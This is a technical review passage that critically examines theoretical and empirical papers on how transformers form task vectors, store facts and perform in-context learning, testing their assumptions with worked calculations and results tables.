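The explanation by chance may not hold for large samples, because the typical size of $\mathbb E[y\bar y]$ falls as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of training prompts. The theorem sets a minimum for $N$ but no practical maximum. To show that some imbalance always remains, the appendix includes a lemma that for each sign, at least one task has a number of training examples that differs from the expected number by 0.5% or more. This can't be true for arbitrarily large samples. If the expected number is a million, the standard deviation of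 the actual number is about 1,000, or 0.1%, so a deviation of 0.5% is extremely unlikely unless there are a vast number of tasks. The failure result therefore seems to need either an upper limit on $N$ or another source of item features.

Attention could be that source. The query contains its item feature at full strength, so attention could learn to favour demonstrations whose item feature has the same sign. This would make $\mathbb E[y\bar y]$ positive in a sample of any size. The two changes would also reinforce each other, because favouring those demonstrations lowers the loss only if $W_V$ passes their item features on. Bu and colleagues attribute the failure to uneven co-occurrence in the data. They report that the test error stayed constant in various parameter settings, which they don't list. An experiment that varied only the number of training prompts would help distinguish the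 two explanations.

There is also a gap between the lemmas, which guarantee a large item link for at least one task per sign, and the theorem, which states the result for every task. This gap may not matter in the simulations, which have two tasks. With 100 tasks, two contaminated ones would affect only 2% of test prompts.

### Why demonstration training succeeds in the 2024 proofs

In separate 2024 papers, Li and colleagues and Bu and colleagues proved that training on demonstrations works. Their results are compatible with the failure described in this section because the tasks require different things from the demonstrations. In both papers, the answer is a label, $+1$ or $-1$, that already appears in the prompt, so the transformer should pass on what is specific to the matching demonstrations.

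In the capitals task, the item feature in "Tokyo" fits only Japan, so a network that copies from the demonstrations will add Japan's feature to China's.

The 2024 models also use a different input format. They stack each word and its label in one column, and Bu and colleagues note that this lets attention compare the words while later layers process the labels. Their 2025 model treats "Japan" and "Tokyo" as separate tokens and sends both through the same matrices. Attention can't select a demonstration's task concept without its item feature, because "Tokyo" contains both. Only $W_V$ can separate them, and it doesn't do so reliably after demonstration training.

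### Experiments with facts and questions

Bu and colleagues cite two sets of experiments on factual knowledge as evidence that question-answer data matters in real language models. Both vary how a model is trained on facts and then test it on single questions. Neither trains a model on prompts with demonstrations or tests for a task vector, so they are relevant to the theorem only by analogy.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as birth date, university and employer. They also trained the models on one question per fact for half of the people, then tested them on the same questions about the other half, whose facts the models had seen only in biographies.

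| Training | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|
| One biography per person, mixed with questions | 86.6% |
| One biography per person, then questions | 9.7% |
| Five varied biographies per person, then questions | 96.6% |

In the second case, the models could recite the biographies almost perfectly but still couldn't answer questions about them. Larger models and more passes over the text didn't help. To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each fact from a model's activations as it processed a biography. With one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to the sequence of facts before it, which a question doesn't contain. With five reworded and reshuffled biographies per person, classifiers could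 read nearly all six facts before the first one appeared in the text.

This resembles the failure in the theory, where training also links an answer to content that happened to come before it, and that content is absent or misleading at test time. But the remedy in the third row is to train on more varied statements and add questions only afterwards. So mixing in questions from the start is not the only way to make facts retrievable.

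Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, made a similar comparison using pretrained Llama, Pythia and Qwen models with up to 4 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on biographies of 10,000 invented people and on questions about half of them, either mixed together or in two stages. On questions about the other half, the Llama model scored 74.7% after mixed training and about 36% after two-stage training. Both versions had learned the biographies and could answer their training questions, so they differed in how well they retrieved facts they had already stored.

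Zhang and colleagues then compared the gradients from a biography and from a question about the same person. In mixed training, the two gradients were closely aligned for facts the model recalled correctly, with a consistency of about 0.8 to 1. In two-stage training, consistency stayed below 0.7 even after training on questions began. The model's internal representations of the two formats were also more closely aligned in mixed training.

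They also identified "shared parameters", the weights that both formats changed strongly. To test their importance, they first searched for a small set of fine-tuned weights that could restore most of a model's recall when inserted into the pretrained model. They then repeated the search with the shared parameters reset to their pretrained values. Accuracy fell from 69.9% to 11.7% in the Llama model with mixed training, and from 33.0% to 5.4% in the two-stage model. Zhang and colleagues emphasize the larger drop in percentage points after mixed training, but both models lost about five sixths of their restored accuracy, so the shared parameters seem about equally important to whatever recall each model has. Mixed training produces more of them, with 0.47 million in the restored set against 0.38 million after two-stage training.

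Another test by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to the question-answer sentences in the theory. They gave a model different parts of a biography and trained a classifier to predict the next fact from the model's activations. The classifier predicted much better when the input included the words for the relation, such as "was involved in work as". After mixed training, the name and relation alone gave 81.6% of the accuracy of the full preceding text for predicting a person's job, compared with only 47.8% after two-stage training. A question contains only the name and the relation, which correspond to the query word and the task concept $a_k$ in the theory.

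However, the theory doesn't predict the effect of mixed training. The theorem of Bu and colleagues groups statements with questions and separates both from prompts with demonstrations, whereas the experiments compare ways of combining statements with questions. The network in the theory also has no individual facts to memorize, because adding $a_k$ to any query of the task gives its answer. But an invented person's employer can't be derived from the name and a general "employer" vector unless training has already stored that fact. A direct test of the theorem would train one language model on single questions and another on lists of demonstrations about the same facts, then measure how much item-specific content their task vectors contain.

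## New tasks and prompts that mix tasks

Li and colleagues also prove that their trained networks can do tasks absent from training, and so do Bu and colleagues in both of their papers. In all three papers, the network has to recognize the new tasks by directions that training has already strengthened. The theorems differ in how freely the new tasks may combine those directions.

### New patterns built from old ones

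Li and colleagues go beyond unseen pairings of trained patterns and consider patterns that never appear in training. Each new relevant pattern is a linear combination of the old ones,

$$\mu'_j=\sum_{i=1}^{M_1}k_{j,i}\,\mu_i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{M_1}k_{j,i}\ge1 .$$

The coefficients may be negative, but the new patterns must be perpendicular to one another and as long as the old ones, so the squares of each pattern's coefficients add up to 1. New irrelevant patterns must lie in the span of the old irrelevant ones. The error on the new tasks is again $O(\varepsilon)$ under the training conditions of the main theorem, if the test prompt is long enough to include the query's pattern.

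With three old patterns, for example, the new ones could be

$$\tfrac13(2\mu_1+2\mu_2-\mu_3),\qquad \tfrac13(2\mu_1-\mu_2+2\mu_3),\qquad \tfrac13(-\mu_1+2\mu_2+2\mu_3).$$

Each contains all three old patterns, and its coefficients sum to exactly 1.

The condition on the sum makes sense because the ReLU neurons' input weights point along the average pattern $\bar\mu$. Since $\langle\mu'_j,\bar\mu\rangle=(\beta^2/M_1)\sum_i k_{j,i}$, a sum of 1 activates the neurons as strongly as a trained pattern, and a negative sum can deactivate them. Attention doesn't require this condition. If training has strengthened all the old patterns equally, the score between two inputs with the same new pattern depends on the squares of the coefficients, so their signs don't matter.

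To test the condition, Li and colleagues trained the small GPT-2 and varied the coefficient sum of one new pattern. The classification error stayed below 1% when the sum was at least 1 and rose when the sum was smaller. They conclude that the condition is necessary, but the theorem proves only that it is sufficient. In the earlier example with three demonstrations, the idealized neurons received 1.5 from the input and $\pm0.6$ from the label. With a coefficient sum of $S$, the input part becomes $1.5\,S$. The network still predicts the right label for any $S$ above $-0.4$, but the hinge loss is larger when $S$ is below 0.4.

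### Exchanging the parts that decide the label

The 2024 paper by Bu and colleagues also concerns tasks with two labels. The words in task $k$ have the vectors $a_k+b_k$ and $a_k-b_k$, where $a_k$ marks the task and the sign of $b_k$ decides the label. The label vectors have the same form, $c_k\pm d_k$. A new task's $a$ may be any non-negative combination of the old $a_k$, and its $b$, $c$ and $d$ may be formed from the old ones in the same way. The new vectors don't have to be perpendicular, but the new $b$ must be at least as long as the new $a$, and the new $d$ at least as long as the new $c$.

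Negative coefficients could make the labels conflict. The trained network maps both $+d_1$ and $+d_2$ to the label $+1$, so a label vector containing $d_1-d_2$ would push the output in opposite directions.

The result also allows any prompt length and any frequencies of the tasks, as long as at least one demonstration has the query's label and each word is equally likely to have either label. Bu and colleagues simulated three shifts with a network trained on two equally common tasks and four demonstrations per prompt:

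- prompts with five or two demonstrations
- one task in 80% of the prompts and the other in 20%
- exchanged label parts, so that the words become $a_1\pm b_2$ and $a_2\pm b_1$

They report that the network tolerated all three. The change in frequencies is a mild test. If the average error over two equally common tasks is $\varepsilon$, neither task can have an error above $2\varepsilon$, so the average error with an 80/20 split is at most $1.6\,\varepsilon$. Short prompts are a harder test because, with two randomly chosen demonstrations, a quarter of prompts contain no example with the query's label, and the theory excludes those prompts.

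During training, attention becomes much more sensitive to the $b_k$ directions, while its sensitivity to the $a_k$ directions stays near its starting value. When label parts are exchanged, a query with $+b_2$ therefore still attends to demonstrations with $+b_2$, whichever task part comes with it.

However, the proposition doesn't cover this simulation. In the training data, the inner product of a task's two word vectors must be positive. It equals $\|a_k\|^2-\|b_k\|^2$, so $a_k$ is always longer than $b_k$ (8.7 versus 5.0 in the simulation). The proposition requires the reverse for new words. Read literally, it doesn't cover even the words the network trained on, so either the condition is a mistake or the network generalizes more widely than the proof shows.

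### New dictionaries

Proposition 3.4 in the 2025 paper by Bu and colleagues states that after question-answer training, the network also works with a new dictionary if every new task concept is a non-negative combination of the old $a_k$, and if all new task concepts, item features and common words are perpendicular vectors of length 1.

Together, these conditions restrict the new task concepts to non-overlapping groups of the old ones. The inner product of $\sum_kc_ka_k$ and $\sum_kc'_ka_k$ is $\sum_kc_kc'_k$. None of the terms can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero, and two new concepts therefore can't share an old one. Suppose that the old concepts are capitals ($a_1$), national flowers ($a_2$) and currencies ($a_3$).

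| New task concepts | Allowed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $0.8a_1+0.6a_2$ and $a_3$ | Yes | They have no old concept in common |
| $(a_1+a_2+a_3)/\sqrt3$ | Yes | There is only one group |
| $(a_1+a_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(a_2+a_3)/\sqrt2$ | No | Both contain $a_2$, and their inner product is 0.5 |
| $(2a_1+2a_2-a_3)/3$ | No | One coefficient is negative |

If there are as many new concepts as old ones, each group has a single member, so none of the "new" concepts is actually new. An unrelated task, such as naming a country's longest river, would need its own direction, which the proposition doesn't allow.

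The ban on negative coefficients looks stricter than necessary. Ignoring the weak links between different concepts, the amount of a new concept $a^*=\sum_kc_ka_k$ that remains after $W_V$ has transformed it is

$$a^{*\top}W_Va^*=\sum_kc_k^2\,w_k ,$$

which is positive whatever the signs of the $c_k$. The attention score has the same form. The network should therefore also handle the combination in the last row, provided that training has strengthened all the old concepts about equally.

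Item features, by contrast, can be completely new. A country might have a feature $b^*$ that is perpendicular to everything in the training data. Question-answer training doesn't train $W_V$ on item features, so $W_V$ handles old and new ones the same way, and $b^*$ reaches the output through the residual connection. With a clean task vector, the new answer $(a_k+b^*)/\sqrt2$ beats the query word by 0.38, the same margin by which "Beijing" beats "China".

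Bu and colleagues compare this with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that texts about frequently mentioned people help a model retrieve facts about rarely mentioned ones. The comparison is limited because the network in the theory has no individual facts to learn.

### The mixed task vector

Proposition 3.4 also covers prompts whose demonstrations share two or three tasks, with a limit on how often the words relate to other tasks. The printed limit is impossible to satisfy because it requires the total number of links between words and tasks to be far smaller than a tenth of the number of demonstrations, and every word has at least one link. Bu and colleagues presumably meant to count only links to tasks that the demonstrations don't share.

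For a prompt that shares a set $\mathcal K$ of tasks, they write that the network would "likely" form a mixed task vector,

$$h_0\approx\sum_{k\in\mathcal K}w_k\,a_k,\qquad w_k>0,\qquad \sum_{k\in\mathcal K}w_k=1 .$$

They interpret $w_k$ as the probability that the network gives to task $k$. The mixture then resembles Bayesian model averaging, which works out the prediction for each possible task and averages these predictions according to how probable each task is:

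$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_k p(\text{answer}\mid\text{task }k,\text{query})\;p(\text{task }k\mid\text{prompt}).$$

But weights that sum to 1 don't fit the model's normalization. The vector $\sum_kw_ka_k$ has length $\sqrt{\sum_kw_k^2}$, which is below 1 unless one task has all the weight. After normalization, the squares of the weights sum to 1 instead. The claim can therefore hold only up to scale, so only the ratios between the weights are meaningful.

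Take an equal mix of national symbols ($a_1$) and national flowers ($a_2$). The weights of 0.5 each give a vector of length 0.707, and normalization raises them to 0.707 each. If "China" has both meanings, the output is

$$h=0.707\,(a_1+a_2)+\underbrace{0.1a_1+b_1+0.1a_2+b_2}_{\text{China}}=0.807\,(a_1+a_2)+b_1+b_2 .$$

"Panda" and "Peony" tie with a score of 1.278, while the two dictionary entries for "China" score 1.075. The answers lead by 0.20, about half the lead with a single task. If the query has only its symbol meaning, "Panda" still scores 1.278 but "Peony" drops to 0.5, so the query can determine the answer when the demonstrations don't. With three equally weighted tasks, the lead shrinks to 0.12. By this arithmetic, the answers stay ahead for up to seven tasks, so the proposition's limit of three is conservative.

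The Bayesian reading works less well when the weights are unequal. Suppose national symbols are four times as probable as national flowers. Normalization turns the weights 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.970 and 0.243, and the scores of "Panda" and "Peony" then differ by 0.51. The softmax makes "Panda" only $e^{0.51}\approx1.7$ times as probable as "Peony", whereas Bayesian averaging would make it four times as probable. Even if all the weight goes to symbols, the ratio reaches just 2.

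The network also accumulates evidence differently from a Bayesian. If every demonstration appears twice, each copy gets half the original's attention and the task vector stays the same. A Bayesian who treated the copies as fresh evidence would square the odds, from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1 if both tasks were equally likely beforehand. The mixed vector is thus a weighted average of what the demonstrations contain, which need not match the posterior probability of each task given the evidence.

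### Mixtures that follow the posterior

Deeper transformers can come much closer to a posterior, as Yan and colleagues found by training small ones on data for which they could calculate it exactly. Each sequence in their data comes from a hidden task. In one experiment, the task is a biased six-sided die and the sequence is a series of rolls. If die $k$ shows face $a$ with probability $p_{k,a}$, and face $a$ has come up $n_a$ times so far, then

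$$P(\text{die }k\mid\text{rolls})=\frac{\prod_ap_{k,a}^{\,n_a}}{\sum_j\prod_ap_{j,a}^{\,n_a}} .$$

Another experiment uses linear regression with six input variables. A third uses Markov chains, in which the probabilities for each token depend on the token before it. The networks have 16 layers for regression and 6 for the other experiments.

Yan and colleagues trained each network on three tasks and fitted its residual stream at position $t$ as

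$$h_t\approx m_t+\sum_{k=1}^{3}w_{t,k}\,\theta_k+e_{s_t},\qquad w_{t,k}\ge0,\qquad\sum_kw_{t,k}=1 .$$

Here $m_t$ is the average over all sequences, $\theta_k$ is the task vector, and $e_{s_t}$ depends only on the current token. Each task vector is a difference from the average over tasks, so weighting the task vectors equally gives zero, which represents complete uncertainty.

In all three experiments, the fitted weights followed the posterior closely as the sequence grew. The table gives the figures for a middle layer of the Markov-chain network, with random vectors of the same length for comparison. The Hellinger distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

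| Agreement between weights and posterior | Task vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the posterior's variance explained ($R^2$) | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Same task ranked first | 100% | 72% |

To check that the network uses these weights, Yan and colleagues replaced them with random mixtures and let the network finish its computation. Its predictions moved towards the ideal predictions for the new mixture. In the Markov-chain network, the average KL divergence, which measures the mismatch between predicted and ideal probabilities, fell from 0.23 to 0.06. Predicting from only the most probable task in the mixture would have left it at 0.09. Swapping two task vectors left it at 0.14, so the network responds to the individual vectors and not just to the plane they span.

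The pattern is strongest in the middle layers. In the last two layers of the Markov-chain network, the fit explains only 60% and 52% of the variance, because the residual stream increasingly encodes the next-token prediction.

Theorem 1 in the paper describes one way for a network to use such a mixture with two additional transformer blocks. One block looks up each task's prediction and averages the predictions using the mixture's weights, and the other helps convert the result into the network's output format. The theorem covers only what a network can express, so the evidence about what training produces comes from the experiments.

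### Tasks outside the trained mixture

Mixing task vectors can't represent every new task. Three task vectors that sum to zero span at most a plane, whereas a six-sided die has five probabilities that can vary independently. Yan and colleagues prove that when new tasks vary in many more ways than the task-vector subspace has dimensions, a network that predicts them well must move its residual stream away from that subspace. The proof assumes that similar internal states give similar predictions, and it doesn't determine the direction of the move.

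They studied this by adding rarer tasks to the training data. Three major tasks made up 90% of the sequences, and between 1 and 1,024 minor tasks shared the other 10%. The new tasks at test time were fresh random draws. A network can predict a new die without recognizing it, by using the smoothed frequencies

$$P(\text{next roll}=a)=\frac{n_a+1}{t+6}$$

after $t$ rolls. With few minor tasks, the networks' predictions were closer to Bayesian averaging over the trained tasks. With many, they were closer to estimates from the prompt like this one.

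In the Markov-chain network, the changeover came at about 150 minor tasks. Narrowing the network's layers from 128 to 32 dimensions lowered this threshold to about 30, and widening them to 512 raised it to about 390. Adding tasks matters mainly because it leaves less training data for each one. When Yan and colleagues kept each minor task's share of the data fixed, the network still relied on the trained tasks even when there were 256 minor tasks.

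At high diversity, the residual stream for new tasks is almost perpendicular to the task-vector subspace. This alone is weak evidence, since random directions in 128 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Yan and colleagues therefore searched outside that subspace for a small set of directions that the network needs for tasks beyond the major ones. They then suppressed either these directions or the task vectors. The table shows how much of the benefit of context the network lost in each case. A loss above 100% means it predicted worse than without context.

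| Experiment | Task vectors suppressed: major tasks | Task vectors suppressed: new tasks | Other directions suppressed: major tasks | Other directions suppressed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Suppressing random directions lowered performance on new tasks by only 2–3%. During training, the directions used for new tasks start inside the task-vector subspace and gradually leave it.

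The new task concepts in Proposition 3.4 all lie in the span of the old ones, so the proposition covers mixtures of trained tasks but not this second ability. Li and colleagues' network comes closer to this ability, because it reads the labels from the prompt and learns to do so only when its training tasks are varied. But none of the three analyses proves that gradient descent creates separate directions for unfamiliar tasks.

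Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. For ordinary tasks such as English-to-French translation, the models' activations moved towards the matching task vector as demonstrations accumulated. For artificial tasks, such as turning "run" into "runrun", the activations stayed nearly perpendicular to the ordinary task vectors. Gemma-3-4B was an exception. This evidence is weaker because Yan and colleagues didn't intervene in these models and can't be sure that the artificial tasks were absent from the training text.

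In a related test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received statements by one of three personas, and the weight on that persona's vector rose from 1/3 with no statements to 0.95 with 128. A posterior should behave this way, but nobody knows the true posterior for such a prompt.

### Sequences without a compact summary

The account fails for the language of hidden bracket strings, where the hidden task is one of the 16,796 balanced strings of 20 brackets (a shorter example is "(()())"). Each sequence consists of random tokens, except that at about a quarter of the positions the next bracket of the string replaces the token. A small transformer learned to predict these sequences almost as well as possible, but its residual stream didn't settle into a fixed vector for each string.

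In the other three experiments, the task and the current token together explained more than 90% of the variance in the residual stream by the end of the sequence. In the bracket language, the task and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variance at positions where a bracket had to match a distant one. The number of open brackets still left 58–84% of the variance unexplained, but the whole string so far left only about 3%. The network was tracking the full history, which no single task vector can represent.

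Dependence on many earlier tokens doesn't cause the failure by itself. The geometry still appeared in Markov chains whose next token depends on up to ten earlier ones, but in the bracket language no fixed number of recent tokens is enough to predict the next one. Bu and colleagues' word pairs avoid the problem because the order of the pairs carries no information about the task, so attention can average over them without losing any.

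## Assumptions about words, facts and prompts

Bu and colleagues prove their 2025 result for an idealized language in which a country and its capital share part of their vectors, unrelated concepts have exactly perpendicular vectors, and every training sentence names its task. Some of these assumptions only simplify the algebra, but others determine what the network has to learn or whether training on demonstrations fails.

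### The link between Japan and Tokyo

"Japan" and "Tokyo" contain the same item feature before training starts, and the proof relies on the residual connection to carry that feature from the query to the answer. The network therefore learns what "capital of" adds to any country without having to learn that Tokyo is the capital of Japan.

Suppose instead that "Beijing" were $a+b'$, with $b'$ perpendicular to the $b$ in "China". Adding a perfect task vector to "China" still gives $1.1a+b$, but "Beijing" would then score 0.78, below "China" at 1.10. Training $W_V$ further couldn't fix this, because $W_V$ receives only the words before the query, which are the same whether the question is about China or Japan.

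The item features don't have to match exactly. If their cosine is $\rho$, "Beijing" scores $(1.1+\rho)/\sqrt2$ and ranks first once $\rho$ exceeds about 0.46. Nobody has measured this cosine across many tasks. The plot of GPT-2's vectors supports a shared feature for two tasks, but in Merullo and colleagues' experiment, adding the vector ranked the right capital first for only about a fifth of countries.

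### Networks that have to store facts

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) gives every token its own random vector of length 1, so the vector for "France" carries no information about "Paris". Each sequence contains a subject, such as a country, and a relation, such as "capital", among random noise tokens. The network has to produce the answer after an end marker. With $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, it has to store $SR$ separate facts, whereas the network of Bu and colleagues needs only one direction per relation.

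A matrix can store such facts as a sum of input-output pairs. Let $e_x$ be the vector of input $x$ and $u_{f(x)}$ the vector of its answer. Then

$$W=\sum_{x}u_{f(x)}e_x^\top,\qquad W e_x=u_{f(x)}+\sum_{x'\ne x}\langle e_{x'},e_x\rangle\,u_{f(x')} .$$

The first term of $We_x$ is the right answer, and the sum is interference from the other facts. Random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions have inner products of about $1/\sqrt d$. With $N$ facts, the interference changes a typical wrong answer's score by about $\sqrt N/d$, plus a few terms of order $1/\sqrt d$. The matrix can therefore store close to $d^2$ facts, as Nichani and colleagues prove up to logarithmic factors.

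Perpendicular vectors would avoid the interference, but only $d$ of them fit into $d$ dimensions, so the matrix could hold only $d$ facts. For GPT-J's width of 4,096, that is 4,096 facts instead of on the order of 16.8 million, ignoring logarithmic factors. The larger figure also requires every input to have a different answer. If many inputs share an answer, the capacity can drop to about $d$.

Their capacity theorem for a whole transformer combines this kind of memory with attention. Attention picks out the subject and the relation and adds their vectors, and a feed-forward layer of width $m$ maps the sum to the answer. Some choice of weights answers every question correctly if, up to logarithmic factors,

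- $md$ is at least $SR$, the number of facts
- the attention heads' combined dimension is at least $S+R$
- $m$ is at least the number of facts that share any one answer.

The attention layer's value and output matrices can also store the facts without a feed-forward layer if $d$ is at least as large as both $R$ and $D$, where $D$ is the largest number of different answers to one relation. Any model needs at least about $SR\log D$ bits to store random facts, so these constructions are close to the best possible. When Nichani and colleagues trained transformers of many shapes, the number of facts a model could recall with at least 99% accuracy grew in proportion to its total number of weights.

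These capacity theorems show that suitable weights exist. To study training, Nichani and colleagues analyse a simpler network with linear attention, perpendicular embeddings and no feed-forward layer. They prove that gradient flow brings its loss to zero from a particular small starting point. If there are many more subjects than relations, the network first goes through a stage, which they call hallucination, in which it ignores the subject. Given a prompt for the capital of France, it outputs the capital of a random country.

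In their experiment with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 answers per relation, the loss started at about 3.5, the logarithm of the number of possible answers (32). It then levelled off at about 2.1, the logarithm of 8, before falling to zero. The theorem would require at least 128 subjects here, so the plateau also appears well outside its conditions. A softmax head with random embeddings showed the same plateau, although the proof doesn't cover it.

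This intermediate stage is the closest counterpart to a task vector in their network, because the relation raises the scores of all its answers together. The network of Bu and colleagues can stop at this stage and take the remaining information from the query. It can answer for a country with an entirely new item feature, whereas a network that stores facts has to train on every new country. The two accounts would be compatible if a model's earlier layers retrieved the stored facts and wrote them into the vector for "Japan", and a later layer added the task vector, but neither proof covers a network that does both.

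### One vector for each task

Bu and colleagues also assume that a task amounts to adding the same vector for every query. The final step of the proof depends on this assumption because the network does nothing after the residual connection. Dong and colleagues give a different account of what the vector does and derive a limit on it that they could test.

Their linear transformers receive regression demonstrations as triples of an input $x_i$, an empty arrow token and an output $y_i=Wx_i$, where the matrix $W$ defines the task. At the critical points they describe, the first layer merges each input with its output and writes a weighted sum of all demonstrations into each arrow. If $X$ and $Y$ contain the inputs and outputs as columns and $\beta$ contains the weights, an arrow holds $X\beta$ and $Y\beta$, up to scale. The later layers run a form of gradient descent on the merged demonstrations.

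Networks trained without the arrows do equally well in this setting, so the arrows don't lower the loss. Dong and colleagues suggest that the arrows act as backup copies, which become useful when training randomly deletes tokens.

If someone copies an arrow's vector into a prompt without demonstrations, the network has just one combined demonstration to work with. This is the basis of the conjecture that a task vector acts like a single demonstration. From one demonstration, a single attention layer estimates the task as

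$$W'=(Y\beta)(X\beta)^\top .$$

This matrix has rank one, so all its outputs lie on one line, and it can't swap two words in general. If $W'x=y$ and $W'y=x$, both words must lie on that line, so $y=cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W'$ to $y$ then gives $c^2x$, which equals $x$ only if $c$ is 1 or $-1$, so the matrix can only swap a word with itself or its negative.

Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama-7B by mixing a task with its inverse. A prompt might contain "a → A" and "B → b", so the model has to switch each letter's case. The table gives accuracies with ten demonstrations and with an injected task vector.

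| Task | Vector, one direction | Vector, other direction | Demonstrations, mixed | Vector, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a ↔ A | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| English ↔ Spanish | 88% | 75% | 64% | 43% |
| go ↔ going | 95% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| go ↔ went | 91% | 96% | 52% | 33% |
| dog ↔ dogs | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% |
| happy ↔ sad | – | – | 83% | 73% |
| A → A (copying) | – | – | 100% | 98% |

The vector works well in each direction separately but poorly on the mixture, except for copying and antonyms, which roughly correspond to the two swaps a rank-one matrix allows. The clearest test is changing the case of letters, where demonstrations always work but the vector gives the right letter in an almost random case. For verbs and translation, accuracy drops partly because the task is harder, since it falls with demonstrations too.

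The evidence that a task vector equals one demonstration is weaker. In Llama-13B, an injected vector and one ordinary demonstration gave similar accuracy on knowledge tasks (69% and 70%), but on linguistic tasks the vector reached 85% and one demonstration only 56%. A weighted sum of ten demonstrations may be more informative than any one of them, but if so, the conjecture is little help in predicting how accurate a task vector should be.

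Adding a fixed vector is even more restrictive than a rank-one matrix. Take two different words $x$ and $y$ of length 1 and any vector $v$. For $x+v$ to rank $y$ above $x$, and for $y+v$ to rank $x$ above $y$, the vector must satisfy

$$\langle v,\,y-x\rangle>1-\langle x,y\rangle\quad\text{and}\quad\langle v,\,x-y\rangle>1-\langle x,y\rangle .$$

The left sides add up to zero and the right sides to a positive number, so no vector satisfies both. Pure addition fails on antonyms as well. Llama-7B still got 73% of them right with an injected vector, so the layers after the injection must do more than add.

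The perfect score for letters with demonstrations is easier to reconcile with addition, because attention can form a different vector for each query when the demonstrations are in the prompt. It can use "a → A" for a lower-case letter and "B → b" for a capital. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that language models often use task vectors in more complicated ways than addition, and limit their explanation to some factual tasks.

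### Perpendicular vectors

The proof can follow each task separately because the vectors are exactly orthogonal. Otherwise, every sentence would affect every task. With orthogonal vectors, a sentence about currencies contains no part of the vector for "capital of", so it changes $w_k$, the strength of the capitals link in $W_V$, only through noise.

The assumption also requires a large enough dimension, because the $K$ task concepts, $K$ item features and $K'$ common words can all be perpendicular only if $d\ge 2K+K'$. Bu and colleagues leave this out of their list of conditions, which requires $d$ to grow only with the logarithm of $K'$. Their simulations easily meet the requirement, with 104 vectors in 3,000 dimensions. GPT-2 medium has about 50,000 tokens in 1,024 dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be perpendicular.

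Small random overlaps would have little effect on the final answer. In 1,024 dimensions, the output $1.1a+b$ has an inner product of about 0.05 with a typical random unit vector and about 0.2 with the best match among 50,000 such vectors, compared with 1.485 for the right answer.

Overlaps between related tasks are more serious. If "capital of" and "largest city of" have a cosine of $\rho$ and use the same item features, then for China, "Beijing" leads "Shanghai" by $0.78(1-\rho)$, which is 0.39 when $\rho$ is 0.5 but only 0.08 when it is 0.9. Park and colleagues' measurements support orthogonality between a category and the differences within it, but they provide little evidence about two tasks this similar.

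*Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simpler problem, that training can also succeed without perpendicular embeddings. Each sequence contains $L$ random tokens, one of which is marked by an extra "trigger" vector. A softmax transformer has to find the marked token and recall its label. The vocabulary has $V$ tokens, whose embeddings are random Gaussian vectors in fewer than $V$ dimensions. The analysis covers three gradient steps: a small one on the value matrix, then large ones on attention and on the value matrix.

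For short sequences, overlapping vectors cost almost nothing. Up to logarithmic factors, an attention-only network needs $d^2$ to be at least $V$, the minimum for storing the labels in this way, and about $V\log V$ training sequences, enough to see every token. If the sequence is longer than $d$, the condition of Vural and colleagues also requires the number of sequences $N$ to be at least of order

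$$\frac{V L^{3/2}}{d^2}+\frac{\sqrt V\,L^2}{d^{3/2}} .$$

Doubling the length multiplies the first term by about 2.8 and the second by 4, while doubling the dimension divides the first by 4 and the second by about 2.8. A narrower network stores more facts per weight but needs more data to learn them. Vural and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that part of this trade-off applies to any method that uses only the untrained network's gradients.

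This makes exact orthogonality seem like a mathematical convenience. But the network that Vural and colleagues study forms no task vector, and its input marks the position that attention should select. A proof for task vectors would have to control the overlaps over a much longer training run.

### A trace of the task in every query

Attention needs the small task-concept component of "China", $0.1a$, to find the word "capital". Without it, the two queries of a task would be $b$ and $-b$. An attention score is linear in the query, so the score of "capital" for Japan would be the negative of its score for China, and attention could favour "capital" for only one of the two countries.

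A task vector could still form under evenly spread attention, so the trace mainly makes attention sharper. It also reduces the answer's lead over the query by bringing the two closer together. With a clean task vector, "Beijing" leads "China" by 0.41 without a trace, by 0.38 with a trace of 0.1 and by 0.20 with a trace of 0.5.

The only direct evidence for a trace is again the GPT-2 plot for two tasks. In a real model, something else could have the same effect. The vectors for all countries presumably share a "country" component, and since $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are separate matrices, training could match that component with "capital" even if the two vectors are perpendicular.

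### Two items per task

Each task has only two items, with opposite features. This makes the item features cancel in the gradient, but question-answer training doesn't seem to depend on it. If a task had $n$ items with perpendicular features, training would turn the task vector towards the average answer, which is $a$ plus the average item feature. The average item feature has a length of only $1/\sqrt n$ and raises all the answers of the task equally. "Beijing" would lead "China" by 0.32 with ten items, and by 0.38 with the 248 countries and territories in Merullo's test.

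The failure of demonstration training depends much more on this assumption. With two opposite items, a few examples like Japan can cancel most of the item feature in "China". In the earlier calculation with four demonstrations, this led to an error of 37.5%. Now take four demonstrations about four different countries, with features $b_1$ to $b_4$ perpendicular to one another and to China's $b$. As before, let attention be even and let $W_V$ pass on item features as strongly as the task concept. The output for "China" is then

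$$h=0.84\,a+b+0.34\,(b_1+b_2+b_3+b_4).$$

"Beijing" scores 1.30, "China" 1.08 and the capital of any country in the demonstrations 0.83. The contamination remains, but nothing cancels $b$, and the network answers correctly for every new country. In this example, the network would go wrong only if $W_V$ passed on item features at least about 2.7 times as strongly as the task concept.
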